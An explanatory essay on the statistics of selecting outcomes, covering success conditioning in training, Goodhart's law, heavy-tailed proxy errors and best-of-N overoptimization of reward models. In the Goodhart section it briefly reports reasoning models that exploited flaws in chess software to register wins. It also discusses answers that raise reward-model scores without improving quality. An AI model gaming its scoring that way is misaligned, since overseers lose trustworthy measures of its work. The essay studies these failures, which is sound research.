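The hidden position of the prize corresponds to the lesion. It caused the expert's choice but had no influence on the model's random pick. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the error of treating that pick as evidence of where the prize is. They avoid the error by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that an action provides no evidence about what was already the case, although what happens after the action still does.

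The error can persist despite contrary evidence. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Machine 3 starts with a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose the model plays it and wins nothing. If the model counts its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33% despite the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

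Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs it mostly played a machine that wasn't the best. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

A language model's actions are the words it generates. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but the assistant later returns to cheeseburgers because its guess is still in the conversation and it treats that guess as if an informed person had written it. Training a model on large amounts of its own text could entrench errors in the same way.

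They expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For example, a model that can see inside the boxes isn't misled by its own choice. Otherwise, recordings of an expert are not enough in general to remove the error, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model acted differently. The training method they propose has an expert available throughout. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and training adjusts the model towards the expert's answer without replacing the action the model took.

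Goal-conditioned planning can fail for the same reason. Asking the model which actions go with winning the prize treats the win as an observation. The model then infers things about the boxes from a win that nobody has observed.

### Comparing the side effects of selecting and choosing

A planner that avoids these errors and chooses the available action most likely to reach the target produces a different pattern of side effects from the pump, because it can change only what its action causes. In the charity example, a fundraiser who can only write letters does not change the death rate of rich supporters, however much money the fundraiser is asked to raise.

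However, an easy target limits the harm from selection but not the harm from a planner. When selection compares two actions a and b, it only adjusts their original odds:

P(a | T) / P(b | T) = P(a) / P(b) × P(T | a) / P(T | b).

An action that people take once in a million runs stays extremely rare when the target is easy to reach, even if the action always works. A maximizer ignores how often people take an action and always picks the one most likely to reach the target, even if its advantage over the alternatives is slight.

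A ceiling does exist for a chosen action, but it depends on the action and not on the target. If people normally take action a with probability P(a), regardless of luck, then harmful runs with that action are already part of the total P(H), and therefore

P(H | do(a)) ≤ P(H) / P(a).

This allows the harm to become a million times as likely if people take the action once in a million runs, and it sets no limit on the increase if nobody has ever taken the action.

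The burning building shows both patterns. Suppose an agent cares only about meeting one of the two targets from the earlier table. A telephone call gets the mother outside within 20 minutes half the time, but does nothing within five seconds. Setting off the gas main gets her body outside within 20 minutes 90% of the time, and throws it 100 metres within five seconds 9% of the time. The table shows the chance of an explosion that meets the target.

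| | Outside within 20 minutes | 100 metres away within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without selection or intervention | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Outcome Pump | About 3 in a million | About 99,999 in 100,000 |
| Maximizer with only a telephone | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Maximizer that can also set off the gas main | 90% | 9% |

The pump is almost harmless when the target is easy, while the maximizer that can reach the gas main is deadly. With the hard target, the pump is more dangerous than either maximizer, because it selects both an explosion and the luck that makes it work.

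Neither method is safer in general. Predicting a maximizer's side effects requires different information, namely which actions it can take and what each one causes, including actions nobody has tried.

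## Copying the actions of successful runs

Success conditioning lies between the pump and the planner. Like the pump, it keeps only the successful runs, but it copies just the actions from them. Someone who follows it takes each action as often as they did in past runs that succeeded. In the telephone example, somebody called the fire brigade in 80% of the runs that ended in a rescue, so a person following the rule calls 80% of the time.

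Write π₀(a|s) for the usual probability of action a in situation s, Q(s, a) for the chance of success after that action, and V(s) for the overall chance of success in that situation. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the action is

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

For the call, this is 50% × 40% / 25% = 80%. The mother's chance of getting out rises by nine points, from 25% to 34%, which is as much as the pump gained from the action. The pump gained another 66 points from luck, and the copy gets none of those.

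### Training on successes

The rule is convenient for training AI systems because it needs records of what happened but no model of how the world works. A developer has a language model attempt many tasks, discards the failures, and trains that model or another one to predict the actions in the remaining runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for models that work as agents. In *Marathoner* (2026), the developers gave a model 53,000 tasks in each of three software set-ups and kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test. If the model tried each task once per set-up, about a quarter of its runs succeeded, and the selection strength was only about 4.

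Other systems learn from runs with many levels of success. A run's return is its total reward. Decision Transformer, a 2021 model, learns to predict the next action from the events so far and the return still to come. When a user requests a high return, the model produces the actions that went with such returns in its training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much simpler network does about as well on most tasks, which suggests that the results come from conditioning on the return rather than the transformer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even training on human preferences can be read as conditioning on preferred outcomes.

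### Counting on luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gave an early and clear account of how copying the actions of successful runs goes wrong. In its gambling task, an agent chooses once among three actions, and the training data contain each action equally often.

| Action | Average return | Runs that return exactly 1 | Share of all runs that return 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
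| Safe | 1 | All | 2/3 |
| Small gamble | −2.5 | Half | 1/3 |
| Large gamble | −5 | None | 0 |

A model asked for a return of 1 reproduces the shares in the last column. It takes the small gamble a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe action returns 1 every time. More data would not help, because these shares already assume unlimited data. The small gamble looks as good as the safe action because all the runs in which it lost were discarded.

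Requesting a higher return can lead to a lower one. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always returns 10 and another returns 100 with a probability of 1%. A model asked for 100 always takes the second action, which returns about 1 on average.

Paster and colleagues state a theorem about when such requests work. It concerns a model with unlimited training data and a memory of the whole run. The model reaches a goal every time if and only if

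P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, goal reached),

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, learning that a run reached the goal must reveal nothing more about how chance events turned out. The gambling task fails this condition, because a return of 1 reveals that anyone who gambled won.

The "if" half of the theorem is sound, but the "only if" half is too strong, because luck is a problem only when the agent can't make up for it afterwards. Suppose a player sees how a coin has landed and succeeds by naming that side. In the records, the player says "heads" 60% of the time whatever the coin shows. Heads then make up 60% of the successful runs, so success carries information about the coin. Yet an agent that copies the successful runs never fails, because in all of them the player named the side that was showing.

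The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, has three steps.

1. A neural network sorts the runs into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict how chance events turned out.
2. Every run gets a new label, the average return of its cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

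In the gambling task, a winning small gamble then has the label −2.5, and a request for 1 leads only to the safe action. The table shows each method's best average result, out of a maximum of 1.0. Conservative Q-learning, the comparison method, estimates the average return of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
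|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent played perfectly, except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the training games came from a player who only used that column. The figure of 0.8 is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues also write that return conditioning never got above 0.2 in this game (a 60% win rate), and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, using twenty times as much data did not improve return conditioning.

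Yang and colleagues object that ESPER can still blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. They instead train the policy on a summary of each run's future, and they require the summary to contain no information about luck. In a game on slippery ice, their method still did reasonably well when most of the training data came from random moves, while return conditioning did little better than copying every run.

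### Why exact copying can't lower the success rate

These criticisms compare the copy with the best possible policy. Daniel Russo, in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, compares it with the policy that produced the data, and the copy looks much better by that standard. In the gambling task, the training data average −2.17, so −0.17 is a large improvement. One example from Yang and colleagues uses two slot machine arms. Suppose the better arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, but only 10% of the pulls in the data are on the better arm. Copying the successes then means choosing each arm half the time, which is far from the best policy but raises the success rate from 18% to 50%.

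For a single decision, the copy chooses each action in proportion to π₀ × Q, so its success rate is the average of Q² under π₀, divided by V. The change from the original success rate, V, is the variance of Q divided by V. A variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall.

Russo proves that it can't fall over many decisions either, and that three quantities are exactly equal in every situation:

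- The relative one-step improvement is the gain in success from using the copy for one decision and the old policy afterwards, divided by V.
- The policy change is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀.
- The action-influence is the square of the standard deviation of Q divided by its mean, and it measures how much the choice of action matters to success.

In the telephone example, all three are 0.36. The improvement is 9 points on a base of 25, the policy change is 0.3²/0.5 summed over the two actions, and the action-influence is (0.15/0.25)².

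Success conditioning changes a policy very little when the actions are about equally likely to succeed. Russo's example is a pair of arms that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, which the old policy chooses equally often. A policy that copies the successful runs picks the better arm 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005 and closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Each round raises the odds of choosing the better arm by about 2%, so it takes about 230 rounds to choose that arm 99% of the time.

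Because the policy change equals the improvement, developers can estimate the improvement before trying out the new model. They compare the probabilities that the old and new models give to actions in the recorded successful runs. If the probabilities hardly differ, the training has barely improved the model.

### How the method treats rare actions

Russo also shows that success conditioning produces the largest improvement possible, to a first approximation, under a limit on the chi-squared divergence. Many other training methods limit the KL divergence instead, which allows much larger increases in the probability of rare actions. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 10% adds 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15, to the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, but about 0.1²/0.000001, or 10,000, to the chi-squared divergence.

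A limit of 1 on the KL divergence allows a one-in-a-million action to reach a probability of about 9.5%, while the same limit on the chi-squared divergence allows only 0.1%. As an action's base probability δ shrinks, its highest allowed probability falls like 1/ln(1/δ) under a KL limit and like √δ under a chi-squared limit. Dropping an action adds only its base probability to the chi-squared divergence.

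However, nobody sets this limit in advance. It equals the action-influence, which can be very large when success is rare and depends on a rare action. Suppose an action that people take once in a million runs always succeeds, and every other action succeeds one time in ten million. The copy takes the rare action 91% of the time, and the chi-squared divergence is about 826,000, so the chi-squared limit offers no protection when the target is this hard.

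### When a copy is more dangerous than the pump

When a task takes several steps, copying successful runs can cause extreme side effects even if the target is easy. Suppose the target is to have the mother outside within 20 minutes. In half of all runs, a fire crew reaches her and the agent has nothing to do. In the other half, no crew comes, and the agent normally waits and fails. But in one in a million of these runs, it sets off the gas main. The blast throws her body out of the building, and the run counts as a success.

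The selection strength of this target is 2, so the pump can at most double the probability of an explosion, from one in two million to one in a million. The copy, however, sets off the gas main in half of all runs, because whenever no crew comes, the only past successes it can copy are explosions. Its success rate rises from 50% to 100%. The theorem allows this because it does not cover harms that the definition of success leaves out.

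The pump discards nearly all the runs in which no crew comes. The copy can't discard runs, so it gets into bad situations as often as the old policy did, and then does whatever worked in the few runs that recovered. To predict its side effects, we therefore need to know how rare success is in each situation, as well as overall. In practice, a sample of 10,000 successful runs would have only a 1% chance of including even one such explosion. If it included none, the trained model's behaviour when no crew comes would depend on how it generalizes from other situations.

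This problem disappears when no luck is involved, as when a language model writes a text and each word it chooses is added to the text so far. If the test for success also involves no chance, an exact copy produces the same distribution of runs as the pump. The copy then always succeeds, and no side effect can become more likely by more than the selection strength.

### Raising the bar for success

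Many tasks give each run a score instead of a clear success or failure. A common solution is return thresholding, which counts a run as a success if its return exceeds some level. Russo compares this with scaling returns from 0 to 1 and using each run's return as its probability of counting as a success, so a run with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance. The success rate then equals the average return, so the guarantee covers the average return too.

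Russo's example has 100 slot machine arms, which the old policy chooses equally often. Ninety-nine ordinary arms average 0.5, with payouts mostly close to 0 or 1. One special arm reliably pays about 0.9. The ordinary arms' payout distributions vary somewhat in shape, but the table simplifies the example by making them identical.

| What counts as success | Special arm succeeds | An ordinary arm succeeds | Copy picks the special arm | Average reward of the copy |
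|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Before any copying, the special arm's share is 1% and the average reward is 0.504. A threshold of 0.8 raises the average reward by more than twice as much as the faithful label does, because it separates the special arm more sharply from the rest. With a threshold above about 0.97, the ordinary arms succeed more often than the special one, so copying favours volatile arms and the average reward falls.

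Russo gives an exact formula for the trade-off. For one decision, the gain in average return from a threshold, divided by the gain from the faithful label, is

√(action-influence with the threshold / action-influence with the faithful label) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the actions' success rates under the two labels. A higher threshold can increase the first factor, but at some point the correlation turns negative.

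The formula reconciles Russo with Paster and colleagues. Copying raises the chance of whatever counts as success. In the gambling task, success is a return of exactly 1, and copying raises its chance from 50% to 83%. This definition leaves out how much the gambler loses in the other runs, so the average return can be negative even when the success rate is high.

### Recent tests in settings with luck

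Failures in newer experiments are smaller than the gambling task would suggest. In *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) simulated a mobile phone network in which users moved about at random. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, Decision Transformer fell from 95.1 to 81.5 when the movement became less predictable, and Conservative Q-learning fell from 94.6 to 84.8. With only 30 test runs and standard deviations near 50, the gap of about three points between their final scores could easily be chance. Half of the training data came from the expert, which may have limited the influence of lucky runs.

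A run can also succeed by luck if the opponent plays badly. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025) trained models on games between two players who moved at random. In one game, a risky opening can lead to a payoff of 15 but averages at most 6 against a good opponent, while the other openings always give 8. A model that aims for 15 has to choose the risky opening. Conditioning on the expected payoff against the best opponent gave the highest worst-case results.

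Repetition doesn't always help. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some conditions, methods that repeatedly condition on returns or goals come close to the best policy if the environment has almost no randomness. In other cases, a tiny change in the environment can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goal. Russo's guarantee doesn't cover these methods because it assumes one fixed definition of success, while they learn many goals at once and use a run that aimed at one goal as an example of how to reach another.

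### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee assumes exact conditioning, meaning that the trained model matches π₊ in every situation it meets. If its prediction error on successful runs exceeds the minimum by Δ, Russo shows that its success rate differs from that of the exact copy by at most

√(M × Δ / 2),

where M is the largest factor by which the copy visits any situation more often than the successful runs did. M is 1 for text generation, and an excess error of 0.02 could then cost up to 10 percentage points. In the fire with the gas main, M is 500,000, because the copy faces the absence of a crew in half of its runs and the successful runs almost never did. The bound is useless there.

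Real training can differ greatly from the theory. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports an experiment in self-distillation, or training a model on its own runs. The original model averaged 0.405 on a set of benchmarks. After training on successful runs it averaged 0.421, and after training on unfiltered runs only 0.205. A model that copied all its own runs exactly would have behaved like the original, so the drop must come from the training process.

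The success label also has to match what the developer wants. A language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and copying that reasoning won't help with the next question. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) drew four answers per question and favoured questions whose retained answers agreed, to avoid lucky guesses. Agreement makes them less likely, but all four answers may share the same mistake.

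Finally, the action and the result must not share a hidden cause, such as the genetic lesion that made people both smoke and fall ill. Suppose doctors can see how ill their patients are, but the records leave this out. Half of the patients are mildly ill. They recover 80% of the time with treatment A and 90% with treatment B, and 90% of them get A. The other half are severely ill. They recover 10% of the time with A and 20% with B, and 90% of them get B. Overall, half of the patients recover.

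Treatment B is better for everyone, but 73% of the patients who recover had A, because A went mostly to people who were likely to recover anyway. A copy that isn't given the severity therefore gives A to 73% of patients, and the recovery rate falls from 50% to 47.7%. Copying every run, successful or not, would have kept it at 50%. The guarantee applies only if the copy is given everything the doctors based their choices on.

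### Learning from failures as well

Success conditioning discards whatever could be learned from failed runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 runs and found that even in the failed ones, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. It used a second language model to judge every step, so that training could also include the good steps from failed runs.

*Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) analyses a method that trains on pairs of actions taken in the same situation, one from a successful run and one from a failed run. Training raises the log-probability of the successful action relative to the failed one until the difference reaches a set margin. The method also uses ordinary success conditioning, with an adjustable weight.

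The telephone example shows what the contrast adds. Give success conditioning a weight of 4 relative to the contrast.

| Training | Probability of calling | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Success conditioning alone | 80% | 34% |
| With contrast, margin of 3 | 90% | 37% |
| With contrast, margin of 0.5 | 78% | 33.4% |

The small margin is harmful because luck reverses some comparisons. In one out of seven pairs with different actions, the mother got out in the run without a call and stayed inside in the run with one. Once calling is ahead by the margin, the correct comparisons stop making it more likely, while the reversed ones keep making it less likely. In this example, any margin below ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, does worse than success conditioning alone.

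Sarangi and Sinha prove that for single decisions, the combination always does at least as well as success conditioning alone if its margin and weight are large enough. It does strictly better if the actions that can succeed differ in their success rates. If every action either always or never succeeds, as when a fixed test checks a complete answer, the combination gains nothing, because exact success conditioning already succeeds every time. For several decisions in a row, they construct a case in which success conditioning alone beats the combination at every margin and weight.

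They also tested the method on a search system that finds passages by generating short phrases that identify them. A separate model scored the passages for relevance. The researchers started from three stages of the system's training, and the table shows the average scores for the earliest and the last.

| Training | Random draws, early | Random draws, final | Top results, early | Top results, final |
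|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
| Success conditioning alone | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.386 | 0.454 |
| With contrast | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.470 | 0.515 |

The combination did best throughout, but part of its lead may come from tuning, since the researchers picked the best of 45 settings for it. Success conditioning alone improved the random draws but made the top results slightly worse. In theory, an exact copy ranks a worse result above a better one only if the original system already did, so the decline probably comes from approximations in the training or the search.

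## Testing whether the score still tracks value at its extremes

When the Outcome Pump selects for donations, the charity does get the money, and the harm is that a supporter has died. The burning building case goes wrong differently, because the explosion takes the mother far from the building, but the user chose distance only as a sign that she would be safe. A faulty scanner can also report a distance that she never travelled.

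The charity reaches a target worth having, though perhaps with too much harm elsewhere. In the fire, the pump reaches its target without achieving what the target stood for, so the result disappoints even a user who cares only about the mother. To detect this kind of failure, someone has to compare the score with the value itself, because a list of side effects won't reveal it.

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for what someone values, and most selectors need one. For example, an employer can't observe how well applicants will do a job, so it selects on interviews instead. A proxy can be accurate for ordinary runs but nearly all error among the extreme runs that strong selection keeps.

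### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise.

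- In the regressional form, the proxy and the value are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets some tall players who aren't very good.
- In the extremal form, selection reaches a range where the proxy and the value are related differently than in ordinary cases.
- In the causal form, the two are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the value.
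- In the adversarial form, somebody games the proxy on purpose.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates the causal form with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without improving it. Selecting the longest answers from a fixed pool would still yield more informative ones. The causal form mainly hurts people who try to change the proxy directly, just as giving up smoking did nothing about the lesion.

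Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see the adversarial form, because their models weren't capable enough to game the score deliberately. Newer models are capable enough. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe reasoning models that had to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

### The optimizer's curse

The regressional form appears even when every estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and 3.24 with a thousand.

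Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures in their paper, but the corrected figures still show the disappointment shrinking as the true values of the options move further apart.

The curse makes people too optimistic, but it doesn't have to make them choose badly. If values and errors are both normal and values average zero, the expected value of an option is

score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

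When every option has the same error variance, this correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. *Embedded Agency* therefore describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, an option that scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 is worth 2.4 on average, while one that scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 2 is worth only 0.8.

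### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The correction above is mild because normal errors rarely get very large. Write the score as

S = V + X,

where V is the value and X the error. Let the value be standard normal, and let the error exceed any level t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A value of 10 has a probability of about 1 in 10²³, and an error of 10 or more has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Practically every score far above 10 is therefore a huge error attached to an ordinary value, as the principle of a single big jump would suggest.

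*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. It keeps only the cases in which the score is at least t, assumes that the error is independent of the value, and lets t grow. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, the average value of the kept cases returns to what it was before selection. The theorem requires the error's tail to be heavier than the value's by more than a factor of t, along with a technical condition that most familiar heavy-tailed distributions meet. If instead the error's tail falls so fast that errors above t + 1 become negligibly rare compared with errors above t, the average value grows without limit, provided that the value has no upper bound.

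*Conditional expectations given the sum of independent random variables* (Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert, 2025) finds the boundary for power laws. The paper addresses how two policyholders should share a large joint loss, but the same mathematics applies here. Suppose the density of the value falls as x^(−a) and that of the error as x^(−b), with both averages finite. If a is greater than b + 1, the expected value at an extreme score returns to the ordinary average. If a is less than b + 1, the expected value grows without limit as the score rises, even when the error has the heavier tail. For example, when a = 4.5 and b = 4, the chance that the value is the large part of a score s shrinks like 1/√s, but in those cases the value is about s, so the average grows like √s. That growth comes from rare cases of high value, and a typical extreme score is still mostly error.

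Many values have a maximum. An answer can't be more than right, for instance. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out this case. When half of all answers are right (value 1) and half are wrong (value 0), the odds that an answer with score s is right are

p(s − 1) / p(s),

where p is the density of the error. A right answer needs an error of only s − 1 to reach the score, and a wrong one needs s, so the odds depend on how much rarer the larger error is. The table compares a standard normal error, a Laplace error (a two-sided exponential, here with scale 1) and a Student's t error with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

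| Score | Right, normal error | Right, Laplace error | Right, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Practically all | 73% | 51% |

An error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9 if errors are normal, 2.7 times rarer if they follow a Laplace distribution, and only 1.5 times rarer if they follow a Student's t distribution. Gui and colleagues prove three general results for bounded values with independent errors. With normal errors, stronger selection keeps raising the average value towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, the average levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t, the average eventually returns to its level before selection.

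If the error is independent of the value, the average value of the outcomes selected by a score threshold can't fall below the average value of all outcomes. This is because, for any given error, the threshold keeps the outcomes with higher values and discards the rest.

### How far a high correlation can be trusted

People often defend a proxy by citing its correlation with the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how strongly one can select on a proxy with a given correlation ρ. If the error is independent of the value, the ratio of its standard deviation to the value's is √(1/ρ² − 1). Their rule of thumb for power-law errors is that selection can be counterproductive when the share of candidates kept is smaller than this ratio. With a correlation of 0.9, it is therefore risky to keep less than about the top 49%, and with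 a correlation of 0.99, less than the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule ignores constant factors, which can be large. The table shows a direct calculation for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.99, and an error whose density falls as 1/x⁴.

| Share kept | Average value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 14% | 0.92 |
| Top 4% | 0.96 |
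| Top 1% | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.84 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.71 |
| One in a million | 0.55 |

The rule is too strict for this example, because selection helps down to about the top 4%, and a correlation of about 0.9994 would make the top 1% safe. But the warning behind it is sound, because at a selection strength of a million, a nearly perfect proxy is barely better than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the value. In the benign case, the value has the heavier tail and selecting on the proxy keeps working.

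The 2024 paper also simulates a recommender system, using a measure of user satisfaction that underestimates how far a user's tastes will drift towards whatever the system shows. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score among the candidates was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this toy model as strong evidence, but the difference between measured and true satisfaction did look heavy-tailed.

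### Staying close to the base distribution

Developers who train language models on human preferences score texts with a reward model, a second AI model that learns from human judgements. They know that these scores have errors, so while training the language model to get high scores, they usually add a penalty for its KL divergence from the original model. They hope this will keep it producing the kinds of text that the reward model scores accurately.

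Kwa and colleagues prove that a small divergence offers no such protection if the error is heavy-tailed. The average score can then rise without limit while the divergence stays arbitrarily small. For example, if a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, only one in 10¹⁸ of the original model's texts scores above a million. Raising that share to one in 100,000, with everything else kept in proportion, increases the average score by 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024.

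The texts have hardly improved, because 99,999 out of 100,000 still come from the original distribution. Raising the threshold to a billion and exceeding it in one of every 100 million texts produces the same gain of 15, with a divergence of less than a millionth.

If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the penalty does work. The best policy under a KL penalty is an exponential tilt of the original, and

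e^(λ(V + X)) = e^(λV) × e^(λX),

so it tilts the value exactly as it would if the score had no error. Weakening the penalty raises λ, and the average value rises with it.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would probably both grow under an ordinary penalty, and the value might too. They consider failure likely when developers hold the divergence near a fixed level.

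They also looked for heavy tails in the scores that two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the medium-sized model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for strings with unusually high scores. If the best string they found made up 1% of outputs, the average score would rise by less than 0.03, while the KL divergence would be about 13, as much as from keeping only the best of 600,000 texts.

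The trick that relies on rare, enormous scores would need far more extreme scores than these. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

### Errors that depend on the value

The measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues had found that quality eventually falls when one optimizes hard against small reward models. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the value, quality shouldn't fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

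In the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, a little dependence between the error and the value is enough to stop selection from raising the value indefinitely. The value is standard normal. If it lies between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Outside that range the score is exact. If the same error applied everywhere, the expected value would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit. With the error confined to values between −1 and 1, nearly all extreme scores come from that range. Kwa and colleagues state that the average value returns to 0, but the limit is actually 1, since strong selection with a normal error favours the top of the range. With either limit, the average value stops improving, even though the only change was to make the score more accurate for the best and worst options.

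Selection can do worse than choosing at random if the errors are largest where the value is low. If the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones, wrong answers can fill the top of the ranking, as the unskilled risk-takers did among the traders. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and their spread depends on the value, ever stronger selection leads to whichever value has the widest errors, so the result is worse than random if that value is below average. In one of their simulated failures, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

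El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the value has no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value, but its tail gets heavier as the value falls. The average value of the kept candidates then falls without limit. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

### What the best of N is worth

Best-of-N selection makes it possible to measure the problem. Line up all candidates by score and let Q(u) be the average true value at position u, where 0 is the bottom of the ranking and 1 is the top. The best of N draws lies below position u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its density is therefore N u^(N−1), and the average value of the selected candidate is

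V_N = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Gui and colleagues credit earlier work for this formula and note that the result depends only on how the score ranks candidates, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. They also note that a large N puts almost all the weight on the very highest scores. At N = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile.

A small defect at the top of the ranking can ruin the result. Suppose Q(u) = u for the bottom 99% of candidates, so that value rises steadily with rank, but the top 1% are worthless.

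| N | Average value of the selected candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.01 |

The defect lowers the average over all candidates by only 0.01, and most tests of a scoring method report averages of this kind.

An additional draw changes the result only if it scores higher than the best so far, so its effect depends on the outcomes ranked near position N/(N + 1). Going from 99 to 100 draws therefore tests roughly the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that V_N can decline only if Q declines somewhere, and that V_N has no more turning points than Q.

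The shape of the error's tail largely determines where results start to decline. For right-or-wrong answers with Student's t errors, the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. A higher correlation between score and value delays the decline. In simulations with a very heavy tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32, but results still declined after that.

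### Tests on real reward models

Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline up to N = 256. When one of them received only the answer, accuracy on the harder problems peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points by N = 256. This decline disappeared when the researchers restored the usual conversation format and put a placeholder where the question had been, so the unusual format may have caused it.

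A second test used public data with 32 responses per prompt, written by four language models, and covered five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Testing 13 reward models on each task gave 65 combinations. The four top-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response in only six combinations, all involving programming. For two of the reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct about 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

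The incorrect programs at the top of these rankings looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often described what their main function did, but less often included examples or checks. Failure also depended on which model wrote the programs. One reward model's top choices were 13 points better than average for programs by Llama 3 8B and 13 points worse for programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

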